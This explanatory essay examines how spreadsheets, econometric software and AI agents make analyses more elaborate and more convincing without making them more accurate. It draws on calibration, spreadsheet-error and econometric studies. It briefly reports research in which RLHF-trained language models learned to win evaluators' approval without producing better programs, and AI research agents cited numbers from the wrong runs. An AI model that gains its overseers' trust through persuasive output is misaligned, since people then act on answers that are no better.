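# When AI makes analyses more elaborate without making them more correct

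## What elaboration, accuracy and apparent rigor mean, and how to measure the gap

*Elaboration* means the variables, models, checks, steps and explanation an analyst adds to the simplest defensible version of an analysis. *Apparent rigor* is elaboration that makes people more confident in an analysis without making its answers more accurate. Spreadsheets, econometric software and quantitative finance models each made elaboration easier, and AI agents, which write and run code over many steps to finish a task, have made it easier still. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), agents ran 4,946 data analyses from start to finish, with a limit of one hour each.

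Suppose a chain of 40 shops cuts the price of a coffee grinder in 20 of them, chosen at random, and keeps the old price in the rest. The manager asks whether the cut raised sales. An analyst answers in two lines that the shops with the lower price together sold 1,000 grinders a week in the eight weeks before the cut and 1,060 a week in the eight weeks after, so sales rose by 6%. An AI agent, given the same question, returns a forty-page report with twelve statistical models, adjustments for weather and local advertising, and a chapter of robustness checks (reruns of the analysis under changed assumptions). The agent concludes that the cut raised sales by 4%.

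The manager is the *overseer*, the person who must accept, reject or act on the analysis. She will probably trust the forty pages more, but whether she should depends on their *accuracy*. Accuracy is how close an analysis's answers come to the truth, scored against outcomes or known answers. *Confidence* is different from accuracy. It is the probability that a reader or analyst gives to the answer being right.

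### Measuring the gap

The *confidence-accuracy gap* is average stated confidence minus the share of answers that are right. Psychologists have used this measure for decades. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1981), in *The Effects of Gender and Instructions on Calibration*, asked 71 people 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions and had them write down how likely each chosen answer was to be right. The men were right 66% of the time and on average put their chances at 76%, a gap of 10 points. The women were right 62% of the time and on average put their chances at 72%, the same gap. Some participants first read three pages explaining probability and calibration, but this made no difference.

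The same subtraction works for readers of reports. In an invented example, one group reads a hundred short reports on business questions whose answers the organisers already know, and another group reads elaborate reports on the same questions. Readers of the short reports are 60% confident on average, and 58% of the answers are right, so the gap is 2 points. With the elaborate reports, average confidence is 20 points higher, at 80%, but accuracy is only one point higher, at 59%, so the gap is 21 points.

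Those twenty points matter once confidence triggers action. Say the manager extends a price cut to every shop when she is at least 75% sure that it works, and otherwise runs another trial. At 60% she runs the trial. At 80% she goes ahead, and 41 times in 100 she acts on a wrong answer. (A hundred reports of each kind is not many, incidentally. A one-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance, and chance could also be hiding a real gain of ten points.)

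The gap captures only part of what "overconfidence" means. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes overestimating one's own performance, ranking oneself too high against other people, and being too certain that a belief is precise. Measured question by question, the gap does not separate overestimation from excess certainty, and it leaves out ranking. Moore and Healy also found that people overestimate their scores on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones. The short and long reports therefore need to cover the same questions. If the short reports covered easy questions and the long reports hard ones, the long reports would show the larger gap even if length had no effect.

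An average gap can also hide differences in how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's instructions described two imaginary people, Paul and Baruch, who each answer 100 questions and get 72 right. Their stated probabilities also average 72%, so both have a gap of zero. But Paul is right every time he claims certainty and half the time when he claims to be guessing, while Baruch is right 80% of the time when certain and 60% when guessing. Paul's stated probabilities are therefore more useful to anyone who has to rely on the answers.

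Paul has more *discrimination*, which for a reader of analyses means the ability to tell correct ones from incorrect ones. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is how often a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Paul scores 0.76 on his own answers and Baruch 0.60.

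In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used this measure, AUC, to test whether longer explanations help readers. Participants read an AI model's answer with an explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Longer explanations made them more confident, but their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence giving the answer and how sure the model was. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old, so the exact scores may not hold today.

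### Four combinations of accuracy and confidence

When someone elaborates an analysis, accuracy can rise or stay flat, and so can confidence.

| | Confidence rises | Confidence stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy rises** | Readers trust a better analysis more | The analysis improves and readers miss it |
| **Accuracy stays flat** | Apparent rigor | Wasted effort |

Elaboration does harm when it raises readers' confidence without improving accuracy, because it leads people to act on answers that are no better than before. If accuracy improves but readers don't notice, the opportunity is lost. Elaboration that changes neither accuracy nor confidence wastes money and reading time.

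An experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) produced two of these combinations on the same puzzles. Twenty-seven people tried visual reasoning puzzles alone, then saw an AI model's answer, then saw an explanation of it, either a written rationale or a heatmap, and could revise their own answer at each stage. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, while their confidence barely changed (3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale). Seeing the explanation then raised their confidence to 3.81, while their accuracy barely changed (49.8% to 48.8%).

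Explanations helped far more on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, than on the puzzles. Participants who saw the AI's answer with its written rationale got 72.5% right, against 48.5% for those who saw the answer alone. The AI itself was right on only 60% of the questions, so the rationales helped people catch some of its mistakes. The contrast with the puzzles could have several causes, since each group had twenty people and a different AI model wrote the rationales. Still, it is enough to show that explanations are neither always helpful nor always unhelpful.

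Training can unintentionally make a system's output more convincing without making it much more correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that win approval from people or from an automatic stand-in. After training, human evaluators approved one model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were barely more correct.

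The table leaves out how confident readers were to begin with, and how accurate the answers were. If readers of short reports are 60% sure and 80% of the answers are right, a longer report that makes them 80% sure closes a 20-point gap, even if accuracy doesn't change. When both rise, confidence can still rise more than accuracy. If accuracy rises by 5 points and confidence by 25, readers' overconfidence grows by 20 points. It is therefore worth computing the gap between confidence and accuracy as well as finding the right cell in the table.

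Apparent rigor does not require fabrication. If the agent had listed twelve models and run only eight, that would be fabrication, and a search of its files would expose it. Fabrication may be less common than reporting real numbers from the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) labelled 256 numerical claims in papers by AI research agents and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agents' files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. These are ordinary errors, which a two-line analysis can contain too. An analysis can have apparent rigor even when all its numbers are supported, because they may all come from the right run of an unsound experiment.

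Long-windedness differs from apparent rigor because it often fails to persuade. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two researchers reviewed papers that AI agents had written on the same topics as the researchers' own, and gave them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the writing "dense and heavily hedged". The papers' problem was not apparent rigor, since they raised nobody's confidence.

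The manager cannot tell from the forty pages alone which cell of the table describes her case. Accuracy and the gap are averages over many answers, and she has only one, which she cannot yet score. Apparent rigor also refers to a change from a simpler version of an analysis to a more elaborate one. To detect it, someone has to produce both versions for a set of questions with known answers, then compare what readers believe with what is true.

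### From two lines to twelve models

Some of the agent's additions deserve the manager's trust. The two-line answer has a known bias, because grinder sales may rise in spring whatever the price. Over the same period, the 20 shops that kept the old price went from 1,000 grinders a week to 1,050. Subtracting their rise of 50 from the rise of 60 in the shops that cut the price leaves about 10 grinders a week, which lowers the estimated effect of the cut from 6% to 1%.

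Elaboration can also measure uncertainty. Even if the cut did nothing, two groups of 20 shops would rarely change by exactly the same amount, so the manager needs to know how often a difference of at least 10 would arise by luck. To estimate this, the manager can write "cut" on 20 slips of paper and "no cut" on another 20, deal them to the shops at random, recalculate the difference, and repeat. The slips have no connection to the real prices, so the shuffled data are *null data*, data built so that the effect being tested is absent. If 380 of 1,000 deals give a difference of at least 10 in either direction, the *p-value* of the real difference is about 0.38.

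*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), from the American Statistical Association, defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result equal to or more extreme than the one observed. In the example, the model is that the price cut had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result below 0.05 statistically significant. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean a 97% chance that the cut worked, and it does not measure the size of the effect. A confidence interval is often more useful to a manager. Here it would put the gain at 10 grinders a week, give or take about 22, so the cut may have reduced sales.

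More variables can make a model worse. Suppose the agent builds a sales forecast with twelve variables from sixteen weekly totals. With so many variables and so few weeks, the model can fit almost every bump in sales, including those caused by a rainy Saturday or a late delivery. Fitting noise as if it were pattern is called *overfitting*. *Challenges in the Analysis of Mass-Throughput Data* defines it by a small error on the data used to build the model and a much larger error on new data. The manager can test for it by keeping the next four weeks of sales from the agent as *held-out data*, meaning data the analyst could not use while building the analysis. If the forecast missed by 5 grinders a week on the original sixteen weeks and misses by 90 on the new four, while a plain average of past sales misses by 40, she should use the average. It serves here as the *baseline*, the simple method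 that a more elaborate one must beat.

The agent's twelve models come from three choices. It can count four weeks or eight, keep or drop shops that closed for repairs, and adjust for nothing, for weather, or for weather and advertising, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. An *analysis path* is one complete set of choices about data, variables, model and test. A single question can have many more than twelve. In *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment*, Mandl, Becker-Pennrich and colleagues (2024) counted 48 paths for one question about blood oxygen and complications after brain surgery, and they left out the choice of which patient characteristics to adjust for.

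*Specification search* means trying many analyses on the same data and reporting only some of them. Suppose the agent's headline result of 4% has a p-value of 0.03, the lowest of the twelve models. If the price cut did nothing and the models were independent tests of it, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The models use the same forty shops, so their results tend to agree and the true chance is usually lower, but it is still well above the 5% that a reader of the headline would assume.

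In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments with no real effect. The person analyzing the data could choose between two outcome measures, add ten observations per group if the first result wasn't significant, adjust for gender, and drop one of three experimental conditions. Using all four of these ordinary choices raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 61%. The researchers then ran a real experiment on 20 students and reported that hearing "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.040).

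None of this has to be visible in the finished report. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave AI agents the same data but opposing prior beliefs. The agents searched different sets of analysis paths and often reached opposing conclusions, and many of their reports passed a methodological review.

Null data can show how much the search affects the p-value, provided someone reruns the whole search. The manager would deal the slips again, fit all twelve models to each deal and note the smallest p-value every time. If the smallest is 0.03 or less in 200 deals out of 1,000, the headline result's p-value, corrected for the search, is 0.20. Mandl and colleagues describe a real case, in which a study linked eating breakfast cereal before pregnancy to having a boy, with a p-value of 0.0034. The study had also tested many other foods, and when critics shuffled the babies' sexes at random,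 they found that a p-value that small would turn up about 28% of the time by chance alone.

The same twelve models can help the manager if she sees all of them. Suppose eleven put the gain between 0 and 2%, and only the model that counts four weeks, drops the closed shops and adjusts for both weather and advertising reaches 4%. She then knows which assumptions the 4% figure depends on and can decide whether she believes them. Simmons and colleagues want authors who adjust for a variable to report the result without that adjustment too. Bertran and colleagues go further and propose routinely publishing the whole spread of results. On one of their questions, about television news and political views, the estimates ranged from negative to positive even among analyses that an AI auditor had passed as valid. Anyone who received just one of those analyses would not have known that the estimates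 conflicted.

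## What spreadsheets did to decisions and to confidence

An overseer who receives an elaborate AI-produced analysis needs an initial estimate of how much the elaboration is worth. Evidence from spreadsheets, econometric software and quantitative finance models can help set one. The spreadsheet evidence has the most direct measurements of both accuracy and confidence, although most of the experiments are small and decades old, and many used students.

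### The what-if experiments

*What-if analysis* means changing a model's inputs to see what it predicts. A manager types in a price, looks at the projected profit, and tries another price. Without a computer, she would have to redo the sums each time.

Fred Davis, Jeffrey Kottemann and William Remus ran experiments between 1991 and 1994 to test whether what-if analysis improves decisions. Participants managed an imaginary factory over a series of periods. They chose how much to produce and how many workers to employ, without knowing future demand, and tried to keep total costs low.

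In *The reliability and factor analysis validity of a new instrument*, Zakaria, Al-Sagoff and Ali@Ibrahim describe a later version of the task in Excel, and its cost formulas show why the task is hard. Hiring or firing workers costs 60 times the square of the number hired or fired. Producing more or less than the workforce's normal output, five units per worker, costs 0.5 times the square of the difference. Holding more or less than 300 units of stock costs 0.02 times the square of the difference.

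Suppose demand jumps by 100 units for one period. Hiring 20 workers to make the extra units costs 60 × 20² = 24,000, and overtime costs 0.5 × 100² = 5,000. Letting stock fall 100 units below target costs 0.02 × 100² = 200. Leaving production alone is therefore the cheapest response to a temporary jump, though a lasting rise would eventually require more workers.

Participants did not see these formulas. The what-if tool calculated the cost of any plan they tried, but only for the demand they typed in. Actual demand varied at random by up to 200 units, and comparing more plans did not help them predict it.

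In the 1991 experiment, about half the participants performed better with what-if analysis and the rest performed worse. All but one believed that it had helped, even when feedback showed that they had done worse with it. Managers in real companies rarely get feedback that clear, because they can't see how the same quarter would have gone without the spreadsheet.

Davis, Kottemann and colleagues (1996) summarise the experiments that followed in *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis*. People who used what-if analysis took significantly longer than people who decided unaided, and their decisions were not significantly better. They still rated what-if analysis as significantly more effective.

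The researchers also offered participants advice from a simple but powerful decision rule. Participants rated the rule about as effective as what-if analysis. Davis and colleagues warn that people who overrate what-if analysis may use it instead of better tools, such as this kind of rule.

The psychologist Ellen Langer called this sort of overconfidence the *illusion of control*, an expectation of personal success higher than the objective odds justify. According to Zakaria and colleagues, the people who used what-if analysis in the 1994 study were more confident that they could control demand.

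Davis and colleagues suggest two explanations. Typing in scenarios may make people feel they are exercising skill, or seeing good outcomes on the screen may make those outcomes easier to imagine and so seem more likely. Kahai, Solieri and Felo (1998) provide some support for the first in *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control*. They found that taking part in model building and data entry raised people's expectations of success. Higher expectations did not go with better decisions, and people who had them were less inclined to think further before deciding.

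Other experiments found weaker effects or none. In *The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence* (Melone, McGuire and colleagues, 1993), participants managed a company's liquid assets for 24 periods, and half of the participants had a what-if tool. The tool generally made no significant difference to performance or confidence. However, the worst-performing quarter of participants with the tool were more confident than the worst-performing quarter without it, and the best-performing quarters differed in the same way.

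*DSS effectiveness in marketing resource allocation decisions* (Lilien, Rangaswamy and colleagues, 2004) found that people who used decision-support software did not necessarily rate their own decisions more highly. Expert judges, standing in for top management, had difficulty telling how good the decisions were.

People can also underestimate their control. In *The illusion of the illusion of control*, Collins describes an experiment in which participants tried to change a screen's colour by clicking a mouse. They tended to overestimate their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, and they underestimated it when clicking worked 85% of the time. What-if analysis may therefore mislead people most when the outcome depends largely on luck.

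### How often spreadsheets are wrong

The what-if experiments gave people a working model, but most spreadsheet users build their own. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combined 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, 3.9% of cells were wrong. Programmers make mistakes at a similar rate, with errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines across four large sets of code inspections. But software teams then spend around a third of their effort on testing, which spreadsheet developers rarely do systematically. When inspectors spent several days on each of 85 spreadsheets in real use, they found errors in 94% of them.

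A low error rate per cell can produce a high error rate per spreadsheet. If each cell has a probability *e* of being wrong, it has a probability 1 − *e* of being right. If errors are independent, a chain of *n* cells is entirely right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

With *e* = 1% and *n* = 100, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At Panko's average error rate of 3.9%, the chance is 63% for a chain of 25 cells and 98% for a chain of 100.

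Panko's earlier paper, *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2003), has data that allow a rough check of the formula. MBA students made spreadsheets to calculate the cost of building a wall, a task whose model solution has 25 cells. Students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet experience got 1.1% of cells wrong. At that rate, the formula gives 24% of spreadsheets with an error, and the actual figure was also 24%. Students with little experience got 2.1% of cells wrong, for which the formula gives 41%, but the actual figure was 35%. The experienced group produced only 17 spreadsheets and the other group 26, so the close match for the experienced group is partly luck.

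The formula can go badly wrong for larger spreadsheets because it assumes that a mistake in one cell doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. But when people copy a cell that contains a mistake, they copy the mistake too. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) cites an audit of 50 working spreadsheets in which each mistake affected about ten cells on average.

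Suppose 100 cells contain ten different formulas, each copied into ten cells, and each formula has a 1% chance of being wrong. On average, 1% of cells are still wrong, but the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. For this reason, *Correctness is not enough* (2008) counts unique formulas rather than cells.

### How sure the developers were

Panko ran two experiments on confidence. In the first, 80 business students turned a one-paragraph description of a company selling microwave slow cookers into a two-year income forecast. The 35 who worked alone estimated, on average, an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% of them had made one, so their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 68 points.

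The other students worked in groups of three. They estimated a 13% chance that their spreadsheet contained an error, and 27% of the spreadsheets did, a gap of 14 points. The gap was smaller than for students working alone entirely because far more of the groups' spreadsheets were correct (73% against 14%). The groups were also slightly more confident that their spreadsheets were correct (87% against 82%), which by itself would have widened the gap.

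Panko later showed one class the results. When he asked the students who had worked alone to raise a hand if they thought their spreadsheet was one of the few correct ones, well over half did.

The second experiment tested a warning. Fifty-five students each built two spreadsheets. Before they started, about half read that 80% of earlier students had made errors on one task and 40% on the other.

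| | No warning (27 students) | Warning (28 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of error, before building | 37% | 56% |
| Expected chance of error, after building | 31% | 43% |
| Both spreadsheets correct | 7% | 25% |

Both groups became more confident while they worked. Panko suggests that people feel reassured when they find and fix some mistakes, although they learn nothing about the ones they have missed.

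Averaged over the two tasks, the gap after building was about 38 points without the warning and 14 with it. Roughly half of the narrowing came from lower confidence and half from better work. The evidence for better work is thin, because the last row of the table amounts to two students against seven. Panko's p-value of 0.040 counts only differences in the predicted direction, and counting both directions would roughly double it. Still, a one-sentence warning takes almost no effort to add.

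The same students estimated a 12.5% chance of error in any single cell. For that rate, the formula gives a 96% chance of at least one error in the 25-cell wall task and more than 99% in the other task, with 42 cells. Their estimates for whole spreadsheets were far lower, so they evidently did not consider how small risks add up.

Readers may make a similar mistake. Panko cites a 1996 experiment by Reithel, Nichols and Robinson, in which people trusted long, well-formatted spreadsheets substantially more than short or untidy ones, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for an error. (Longer explanations of AI answers can have a similar effect on readers.)

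Careful reading catches fewer spreadsheet errors than most people expect. Panko reports that people inspecting spreadsheets found 60% of the errors on average, across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. If a reader has a 60% chance of catching each of five errors, they will catch all five only about 8% of the time. In one of Panko's own experiments, individuals found 63% of errors and teams of three found 83%.

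### Whether the errors mattered

Some spreadsheet errors don't change any result that people use. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) audited 25 spreadsheets from five organisations. They discussed each suspected error with the developer, corrected the confirmed ones and recorded how much the results changed. Of the 117 errors they confirmed, 47 had no effect. Often a formula pointed to the wrong cell, but that cell happened to hold the same number as the right one. Other errors affected parts of a spreadsheet that nobody used any more.

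Nine of the 25 spreadsheets had no errors, five had only errors that had no effect, and eleven had at least one error that changed a number. Most of the changes were below 10%, but the largest was more than $110 million.

These figures may be too favourable, because volunteers chose which spreadsheets to submit and because audits miss errors. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) raises the second objection to an earlier audit by the same researchers, which averaged 3.25 hours per spreadsheet.

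Commercial auditors found problems far more often. In two sets of audits that Panko lists, covering 45 spreadsheets, 91% contained an error that the auditors considered major or that changed a value by at least 5%. Clients probably don't pay auditors to check their simplest spreadsheets, so that figure may be too high for spreadsheets in general. An overseer could reasonably start by assuming about a 50% chance that correcting a large, unchecked spreadsheet would change some number.

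Disastrous errors are rarer, but nobody knows how rare. A commonly cited figure is that 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper". According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), the figure comes from Panko's interviews with two spreadsheet auditors, and hard data were lacking.

The best-known spreadsheet error is in Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), which reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by 0.1% a year on average. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin obtained the spreadsheet and in 2013 calculated average growth of 2.2% instead. One formula had left out five countries, but this explained only about 0.3 percentage points of the 2.3-point difference.

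Most of the difference came from choices about which years of data to include and how to weight the countries. Correcting the formula alone would have left average growth near zero. Reinhart and Rogoff gave each country equal weight, so a single year in New Zealand, when the economy shrank by 7.6%, counted as much as 19 years in Britain. Herndon and his colleagues gave each year equal weight. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but defended their weighting. One argument for equal weighting by country is that 19 years in one country are not 19 independent pieces of evidence.

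Managers disagree about how much harm spreadsheet errors do. For *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*, Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005) interviewed 45 executives, managers and analysts. All but one had come across errors. Of the 44 whose views the researchers could classify, 25 were strongly concerned about the consequences. Ten used spreadsheets for important decisions but were not especially worried, and the other nine did not use them directly for decisions.

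Many of those who were less worried relied on a "sniff test", a quick look at whether the final figures seem reasonable. They argued that an experienced manager notices a wildly wrong total, and that a small error seldom changes a decision. They also said a spreadsheet is only one of the things a manager considers. One financial executive called quantitative analysis "the first 75% of a decision".

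But sniff tests do fail. One analyst happened to find a multimillion-dollar modelling error on the night of a presentation to the board. A large nonprofit used a faulty return-on-investment worksheet for several years, affecting about $10 million in contracts. Managers can report only the errors that someone found, so their lack of concern is weak evidence that the undiscovered ones were harmless. At least eight interviewees also described important spreadsheets that got less review than ordinary ones because they were confidential, urgent or built by a senior executive working alone.

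Organisations would not necessarily have made better decisions without spreadsheets. Caulkins and colleagues say spreadsheets have contributed enormously to decision making, because they let far more people do their own analysis and do it faster. One government analyst often had only half an hour to build or change a spreadsheet, and accepted that some errors would surface later. Without a spreadsheet, someone with so little time might have done no analysis, or made mistakes doing the sums by hand.

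Some organisations also built very good spreadsheets. Powell and colleagues found no errors in the five from a small consulting company, and described them as thoughtfully designed, well documented and easy to understand. But the spreadsheets that a major financial firm used to calculate tax liabilities in the billions were extremely complex and prone to error.

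## What econometric software did to the reliability of estimates

Redoing the sums can settle many arguments about a spreadsheet, but it is less helpful in econometrics, the use of statistics to study economic questions. A computer can do every sum correctly and still produce an estimate that is far from the truth. The main tool of econometrics is *regression*, which fits an equation relating an outcome to its possible causes. A regression of murder rates on executions, for example, estimates how many fewer murders go with each execution among states that are alike in everything else the analyst included, such as income and unemployment.

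### Thousands of regressions

In the 1970s the economist Isaac Ehrlich used a regression to argue that each execution deterred seven or eight murders. According to Crooked Timber's *Disciplines and deterrence* (2007), regression was computationally demanding at the time and "correspondingly highly regarded". Other economists soon reran Ehrlich's data with different equations. Testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee lists three studies that again found a deterrent effect and three that found none.

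By the early 1980s, running an extra regression took almost no effort. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, described economists at computer terminals fitting "many, perhaps thousands" of models and reporting the one or few they liked. This practice, called specification search, was often well-intentioned, but it undermines the standard errors they published. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and the usual formulas for it assume that the researcher chose the model before seeing any results.

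Leamer used murder rates in 44 American states in 1950 to show how much an estimate could depend on the choice of variables. With all 14 possible causes in the equation, each execution appeared to prevent 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. But a researcher who was unsure about ten of the variables could keep or drop each one, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible equations. Leamer also let the doubtful variables enter in weighted combinations and calculated the lowest and highest estimates that five imaginary researchers could reach.

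| What the researcher is sure belongs in the equation | Murders prevented per execution |
|---|---|
| Punishment | 1 to 23 |
| Punishment and economic conditions | 10 to 16 |
| The chance of execution | −2 to 29 |
| Economic conditions | −12 to 26 |
| Economic and social conditions | −4 to 17 |

A negative number means that executions increased murders. Leamer concluded that any inference about deterrence from these data was too fragile to believe.

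In *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, Michael McAleer, Adrian Pagan and Paul Volker argued that extreme bounds analysis was arbitrary in the same way as the selective reporting it was meant to replace. The bounds depend on which variables the analyst calls doubtful, and the most extreme estimates may come from combinations that nobody would defend. A wide range therefore does not prove that sensible analysts would disagree that much.

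Leamer's other point, that more data can't make up for a crude instrument, is harder to dispute. Suppose a roomful of volunteers measure a coin with rulers, and their average is 1.325 millimetres with a standard error of 0.013. Four times as many volunteers would halve the standard error, but if the rulers are too crude, the answer would be no closer to the truth. Leamer's advice is to get a micrometer. In a regression, more data likewise shrink the chance error but do not correct the error from a missing variable.

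### When the arithmetic was wrong

Some packages also calculated results incorrectly. In *The Numerical Reliability of Econometric Software*, Vinod and McCullough (1999) documented serious flaws in some of them and warned that users could not safely assume their software was accurate.

A small example in Vinod and McCullough's *Corrigenda* (1999) shows how rounding can cause this. To fit a line with one cause, the computer solves two equations for the intercept *a* and the slope *b*:

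6*a* + 61.5*b* = 7.261

61.5*a* + 630.55*b* = 74.5053

The slope is 0.457. If the computer keeps only four digits, 630.55 becomes 630.6 and 74.5053 becomes 74.50. Each number changes by less than 0.01%, but the slope falls 27%, to 0.332. To find the slope, the computer divides by 6 × 630.55 − 61.5², which is 3,783.30 − 3,782.25 = 1.05, and rounding turns that 1.05 into 1.35. Real packages keep many more digits, but they can have the same problem when two variables move almost exactly together.

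Packages could also give different results because their developers had programmed different models under the same name. This happened with GARCH, a model of how volatility changes over time.

Developers could fix numerical faults once someone found them, and testers had the great advantage of knowing the right answers. The maker of SHAZAM, which McCullough tested in 1999, improved its formula for the variance and changed its random number generator until it passed every test in a standard set. McCullough (2004) reported that other developers had made similar corrections after their packages failed entry-level accuracy tests, although several econometrics packages still had many deficiencies.

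### Checking econometrics against an experiment

Econometricians rarely know the right answer to a policy question. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, found a case where a randomized experiment had provided a good estimate. In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration offered disadvantaged Americans a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months. The organisers chose at random which qualified applicants got one, so the earnings of those who missed out showed what the trainees would have earned without the programme. By this comparison, the programme raised men's yearly earnings by $886 and women's by $851, in 1982 dollars.

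LaLonde then set aside the randomized control group and put people from two national surveys in its place, as an econometrician without an experiment would have had to do. These are some of his estimates for men:

| Method | Survey of household heads (PSID) | Population survey (CPS) | Randomized controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in earnings after the programme | −$15,578 | −$8,870 | $886 |
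| Same, adjusted for age, schooling and race | −$8,067 | −$4,416 | $798 |
| Difference in earnings growth | $425 | $1,714 | $847 |
| Same, adjusted for age | −$749 | $195 | $856 |
| Adjusted for all observed variables, including earlier earnings | −$1,228 | −$805 | $662 |
| Two-step model of who joins the programme | −$667 | $213 | $889 |

The more elaborate methods were clearly more accurate here. With the household survey, the crudest comparison differed from the experimental result by more than $16,000, and adjusting for all the observed variables reduced the gap to about $2,100. The two-step model, which also tries to adjust for unmeasured differences between people who join and people who don't, usually came closer. But an analyst who stopped at that model would have told the government that the programme reduced men's earnings or barely changed them.

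With the household survey as the comparison group, the simple difference in earnings growth did better than the elaborate models, yet a careful econometrician would probably have rejected it. The trainees were younger than the people in the survey, so their earnings would have grown faster anyway. Their earnings had also dipped just before the programme and were likely to recover. Without the experiment, nobody could have known that the biases in this method would roughly cancel out.

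Tests of the models did not reliably identify the good estimates. LaLonde compared the trainees with a survey group of 118 women who had been on welfare and out of work. These women had earned $937 on average in the year before the programme, against $895 for the trainees, and different methods gave similar estimates. Those estimates passed the same tests as the ones from the real control group, but they were about $2,100 too high. Another estimate for women differed from the experimental result by only $19, but it came from a model that failed the tests.

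The experimental estimate for men has a standard error of $476, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between about −$50 and $1,800. Another estimate may therefore differ from it by a few hundred dollars through chance alone, but chance cannot explain a difference of $8,000. LaLonde also mentions a practical result: by the time his paper appeared, officials had tentatively decided to assign people at random in part of the government's next training programme.

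### The dispute over LaLonde's data

In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion from the same experiment. They used *propensity scores*, which estimate a person's chance of being in the programme, given their characteristics. They compared trainees with survey members who had similar scores and discarded everyone else. Because they wanted data on two years of earnings before the programme, they kept only 185 of LaLonde's 297 male trainees. For this group the experimental estimate of the programme's effect was $1,794, and their own estimates came close to it.

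Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd asked whether this success depended on the sample. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) describes how they tried matching methods on LaLonde's original sample of men, Dehejia and Wahba's sample, and a third sample of people who entered the experiment early. With LaLonde's sample, the estimates again failed to reproduce the experimental result.

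*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reran the comparison with nine ways of adjusting for differences between people, including several that use machine learning. When Dehejia and Wahba's trainees were compared with people in the population survey, all nine estimates were positive and several were close to $1,794. When the same trainees were compared with people in the household survey, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420.

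Imbens and Xu then removed people who had no close counterpart in the other group. This brought the methods' estimates much closer together, but didn't necessarily make them accurate. With the household survey, the estimates were consistently negative, while the experimental estimate for the remaining trainees was $306. The standard errors were large, so this difference could be due to chance. Most modern methods also gave negative estimates for LaLonde's original men.

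A *placebo test* suggests why. Imbens and Xu estimated the programme's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before the training took place, so the right answer was zero. The randomized comparison gave roughly zero, but every method that used survey data gave a large negative effect, so the trainees and survey members still differed after the adjustments. The test cannot adjust for 1975 earnings, which are its outcome. Adjusting for them in the main analysis might remove some of the bias, but the analyst cannot tell how much.

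Estimates for particular kinds of people were poor even when the estimated average was accurate. In the experimental data, estimated effects for trainees with different characteristics ranged from −$236 to $3,817. With the population survey, they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, although one of the most elaborate methods had got the average about right. Imbens and Xu suspect that the well-known successes gave researchers "a false sense of confidence" in modern methods, but they did not measure researchers' confidence.

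The nine methods do not give an overseer nine independent checks, because they all assume that trainees are like everyone else once the analyst has adjusted for the recorded characteristics. If trainees also differ in, say, motivation, all nine estimates can be wrong for the same reason.

### Seventy-three teams, one dataset

LaLonde ran all the models himself. Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) instead gave 73 research teams the same data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and the teams reached opposing conclusions.

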